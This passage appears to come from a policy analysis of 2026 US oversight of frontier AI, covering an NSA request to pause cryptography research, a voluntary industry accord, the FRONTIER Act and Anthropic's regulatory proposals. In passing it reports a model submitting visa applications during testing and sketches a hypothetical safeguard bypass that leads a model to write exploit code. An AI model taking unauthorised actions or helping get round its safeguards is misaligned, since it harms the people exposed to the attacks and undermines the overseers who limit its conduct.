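The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may still propose something firmer. At a meeting in October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, and it asked the president's science council for a report on AI risk, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability". If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end on February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines.

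### The request to pause cryptography research

In the same week that the companies agreed to these dates, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, for a larger concession. It wanted them to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

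The Times relied on unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported, on December 6, that the administration had asked for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every laboratory had agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since pushed back on such accounts. Nobody has published the request.

According to VandeHei, the accord grew out of private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies believed they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, though they had not yet done so. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

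In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the government wants everyone to adopt. The companies also said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

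They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies did not announce a pause or mention that anyone had asked for one. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release because it gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. So the companies publicly accepted secrecy about their results but, as far as outsiders can tell, did not agree to end the research.

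If the NSA did ask for a pause, it probably could not have ordered one, because no statute appears to let the agency stop a private company from studying mathematics. Commerce might have a better case for restricting who learns the results. An unpublished method for breaking a cipher is information that someone could use to build an attack, so it fits the legal definition of "technology" much better than a chatbot's summary of a contract does. Commerce could perhaps require a licence before a laboratory shared the method with its foreign employees, but export law would not stop an American mathematician at the same laboratory from continuing the work.

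### Why a company might agree anyway

None of these accounts describes a threat. Each company does, however, have a lot at stake in its relations with the government, and most of this is a matter of public record:

- **Anthropic** is still under the Pentagon's section 4713 exclusion, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Lutnick has reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
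- **OpenAI** supplies models for the Pentagon's classified networks. In June it held back GPT-5.6 from the public at the White House's request.
- **Nvidia**, which signed the accord but has no reported part in the cryptography request, needs Commerce's permission to sell its advanced chips in much of the world.

The NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June order on early access. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's exclusion, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December 3 meeting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a State Department spokesman, that the task force's first "action", in October, followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested.

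It is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that some of this influenced the companies, because a lawyer advising Anthropic on the NSA's request would have to consider what the government had already done to the company that year. Kessler's July remark that Commerce had "tools at our disposal" was about the early-access process, but a developer could easily take it as a more general warning.

The companies also had good reasons of their own to be careful. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and a leaked attack would harm their customers and expose them to lawsuits. Faisal cited a report in The Information that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told his staff in mid-November not to use the company's models for mathematics that might defeat encryption. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The NSA is said to have made its request at roughly the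 same time. Chen may have been responding to the agency, or he may have reached the same conclusion by himself.

Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence against strong pressure. On November 30 it published four papers on a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. If the Times has the timing right, the NSA had already asked it to pause such cryptography research. The NSA may have approved the papers or been worried only about other work. If neither is true, Anthropic felt free to ignore at least part of the request, even though it was still trying to get the Pentagon's exclusion overturned.

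To decide whether the NSA had coerced the companies, a court would look at what the agency's officials said and whether they mentioned adverse consequences. Only the officials and the companies know what was said. The companies are also the only parties likely to sue, and they have described their work with the government as close and cooperative.

### Quick and informed, or secret and unenforceable

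In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions unanswered. Voluntary terms are quicker. The companies agreed to the December dates 65 days after signing, while GSA took about seven months to go from its first draft of an AI contract clause to one in force, even though it put off formal rulemaking.

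Developers also know things that officials do not. Trump made this point when he said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, found the cryptographic weaknesses in models that nobody else had. The companies might have been slower to report the weaknesses if they had expected a penalty or a public order for doing so. VandeHei thought the companies and the government had handled the problem in a "smart, proactive" way.

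Critics reply that a promise with no penalty for breaking it will fail when it is most needed. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the harm. A developer that receives a bad audit six weeks before a major launch has a strong commercial reason to go ahead, and under the accord only its own board can stop it.

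Informal requests are also hard to review. VandeHei compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". His claim is hard to check because he did not name them, and the only publicly known cases are Anthropic's two models and the limited release of GPT-5.6. If he is right, officials have been making decisions much like licensing without publishing criteria or reasons, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with them is unlikely to complain.

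Secrecy is much easier to justify for the cryptography request than for the accord. A public order naming the weak ciphers would have shown attackers where to look before banks and hospitals could replace them. But the NSA could have put its request in writing and shown it to the congressional intelligence committees, which routinely handle classified material. The accord needs hardly any secrecy, because the companies could publish their minimum standards, their auditors' names and the audit deadlines without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

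## Proposals to replace case-by-case orders with a statute

The administration's letters, orders and requests of 2026 were based on laws Congress had written for other purposes, or on no law. Several proposals would set new rules for frontier models, and some would give the government explicit power to stop a model. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

### The White House framework of March 2026

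On March 20, 2026, seventeen days after Hegseth signed the two exclusions of Anthropic, the White House published a four-page "National Policy Framework" for AI legislation. According to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), the framework contains 27 recommendations prepared by David Sacks and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and relies on existing agencies for oversight. Its main request is for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" (quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*). States would keep their powers to fight fraud and protect children and consumers.

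The policy framework covers national security among other topics, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) pointed out that it gives no details on how to turn its proposals into law. It therefore offers little guidance on who could stop a model, what evidence they would need or how the decision could be appealed. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the policy framework also cautions Congress against vague standards, yet the early-access framework that officials finished in August reportedly doesn't clearly define the models it covers.

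These recommendations are not binding. The White House said in March that it hoped to work with Congress on bills within a few months. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) described quick passage as unlikely in an election year, and no bill passed in that time.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed public proposal is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, had signed the June letter asking Lutnick to explain his export order. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

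The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties increase with the developer's size. All of them would publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about serious incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to hire an evaluator licensed by Commerce and give it access to their unredacted records at any time.

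Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping control.

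The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away, so a secretary would have more room to act than the word "imminent" suggests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected from the other side, complaining that the bill lets developers make the first decision on whether to release a dangerous model, though they have a strong incentive to do so, and that the bill's override of state laws never expires.

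### What Anthropic has asked for

The Pentagon's exclusion and the export order both targeted Anthropic, yet the company favours a statutory power to block unsafe models. Its proposals have changed a good deal over six months.

In June, days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which cannot fly until they pass safety tests. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay lists four possible grounds for government action: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, and a finding that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It also includes several optional protections for developers, such as barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk and requiring it to sue for any remedy.

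By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained and published it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, wrote that the bill would let Commerce block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, with damage thresholds close to those in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

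Hashim saw the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That seems right, and the motive is understandable after the events of June. But the draft would also have limited what a careful government could do about a truly dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

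The plan Amodei published on November 30 goes much further than the draft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called it an early outline. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its parts:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
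- mandatory testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, with a government power to block releases, training and internal use;
- outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access an employee has;
- a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one;
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The fourth is meant to prevent AI from improving itself with no human involvement. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself, though Amodei still opposes a general pause.

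The proposals compare as follows on the points that mattered most in June. For the October draft, the last three answers are what its reliance on a court implies:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks | "The government" |
| On what evidence | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one for a short order | Proof of a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Mandatory tests that reveal an "unacceptable risk to the public" |
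| With what notice | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | The developer answers Commerce's petition | Left to a "well-defined administrative process" |
| For how long | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | As long as the court orders | Not fixed |
| With what appeal | A quick hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | The ordinary appeals courts | Left to the same process |

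### A ban written into law

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill's term "superintelligence" is narrower than Trump's new official name for all AI.

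Under a ban, Congress makes the main decision in advance. Officials would only have to show that a model had a forbidden trait, not that it was likely to hurt anyone. That leaves less room for favouritism but makes the list of traits extremely important, and Reason argued that the bill's list would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

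### Supply-chain exclusions and usage limits

The FRONTIER Act would not have prevented the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Section 8 of the act would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Hegseth acted because he thought Anthropic was an unreliable supplier. Anthropic's June framework does not cover purchasing either.

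Congress would have to change that law separately, in a defence authorisation act or a standalone bill. To protect American suppliers, it could amend section 4713 to require evidence of deliberate tampering, or state that a usage limit the supplier has disclosed is not a supply-chain risk. If Congress sided with the Pentagon, it could instead require every defence contract for AI to contain the "all lawful purposes" term. It could also write Anthropic's two limits into law, restricting autonomous weapons and the purchase of Americans' data, so that they applied to the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. That would address the Pentagon's best argument, that elected officials rather than companies should set such rules. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these changes.

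### A suspected safeguard failure under two proposals

Suppose a large developer releases a model, and three days later a customer's researchers bypass its safeguards. The model then finds several software flaws and writes code to exploit one of them. The customer's chief executive reports this to the Treasury, much as Amazon's did in June.

On day 1, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the flaw, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. The order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and what the developer must do to end it. Lutnick's letter in June contained very little of this. Under Anthropic's October draft, officials would start writing a court petition, and the model would stay online unless the developer withdrew it. Neither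 Stanciuc nor Hashim mentions a provisional order in the draft, although Anthropic had suggested one in June. A judge might grant a short restraining order.

**By day 10**, the developer has built a filter that blocks the technique. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions. If the secretary says it hasn't, the developer can ask for a hearing where the secretary must justify the order. Under the October draft, the two sides are probably still exchanging evidence in court. Commerce would struggle, because a few minor flaws fall far short of $1 billion of damage, and the filter weakens its case further.

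On day 30, a provisional order could still be in force, since it lasts 45 days. A final order could then add 90 days, for a total of 135, before the secretary needed a new finding. The government kept Fable from the public for less than three weeks in June, so the statute would have allowed a much longer shutdown than the one that prompted calls for a statute. Under the October draft, by day 30 the court may have ruled, or Commerce may have dropped a petition about a flaw that no longer exists.

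The October draft gives the better result if the bypass was as harmless as Anthropic said the June one was, but ten days of argument in court would be far too long if the bypass let criminals attack hospitals.

Both proposals leave gaps. Trahan's summary sets no deadline for the hearing and does not specify how long the developer gets to fix a problem, so a secretary might argue that 90 minutes was enough. The FRONTIER Act's definitions could either support or undermine Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could write the same code. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favours the developer. But the bill's exception for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival chatbot does not count as a public source.

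Commerce might also avoid section 8 by sending another export letter. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in June, and a future secretary could argue that this ground is separate from catastrophic risk. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would make such a letter easier to defend.

### Discretion or a statute

The best argument for leaving these decisions to officials is that legislation is slow and models change quickly. Amodei acknowledged in June that AI could be transformed in the years Congress takes to act. The FRONTIER Act, for example, could become outdated because the bill would let Commerce raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half as much computation, the model could fall outside the law until Congress amended it. Anthropic's October draft was even more rigid,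 according to Hashim, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe.

Officials also sometimes need secrecy, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found. This is a weaker reason to avoid a statute, since a law can require officials to give reasons without making them public. The FRONTIER Act would send each order to Congress and let developers redact public reports for national security.

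The argument for a statute rests largely on the safeguards missing in June, when Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models and no published rule explained why. Anthropic's framework would require an agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and forbid it to favour or penalise a developer for unrelated reasons. Written grounds would let a developer show that officials had made a factual mistake. A time limit would force officials to review their decision even if nobody sued.

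However, a statute does not guarantee close judicial review. Section 4713 has similar safeguards, and Anthropic still lost under it because two judges deferred to Hegseth's assessment. Appeals under the FRONTIER Act would go to the same court, the D.C. Circuit. The act's most useful protections may therefore be the expiry dates and the secretary's duty to justify his order at a hearing, which both apply before a case reaches that court.

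### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. He had already argued in September that developers who want to slow down need no permission from Washington (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He had also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

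Anthropic has a commercial interest in regulation. Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company must keep its place in what is effectively an oligopoly. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is asking everyone to slow down while running the company that is winning. A limit on the whole industry's pace could preserve that lead. But the leader would also give something up, because the company with the strongest model gains most from using it to build the next one.

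Several details of the proposals count against the charge. Anthropic's June framework exempts any developer with less than $500 million of yearly AI revenue, unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on research, so it would not apply to a typical start-up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not protect companies from being sued. A company trying to weaken regulation would usually want one lenient federal law to replace stricter state ones. The October draft fits the charge better, because it would have overridden some state laws and let evaluators certify themselves.

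Amodei responds to the point about permission by arguing that one company can put everyone at risk by refusing to slow down, however careful the others are. Leaving decisions to officials does not prevent regulatory capture either. Sacks himself helped stop the May version of the early-access order, and three of the largest developers won a change to the secret framework that followed. Because a bill is public, a small company can at least read it and object.

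Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesman for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected Trump to veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes to limit the president's discretion without his consent.
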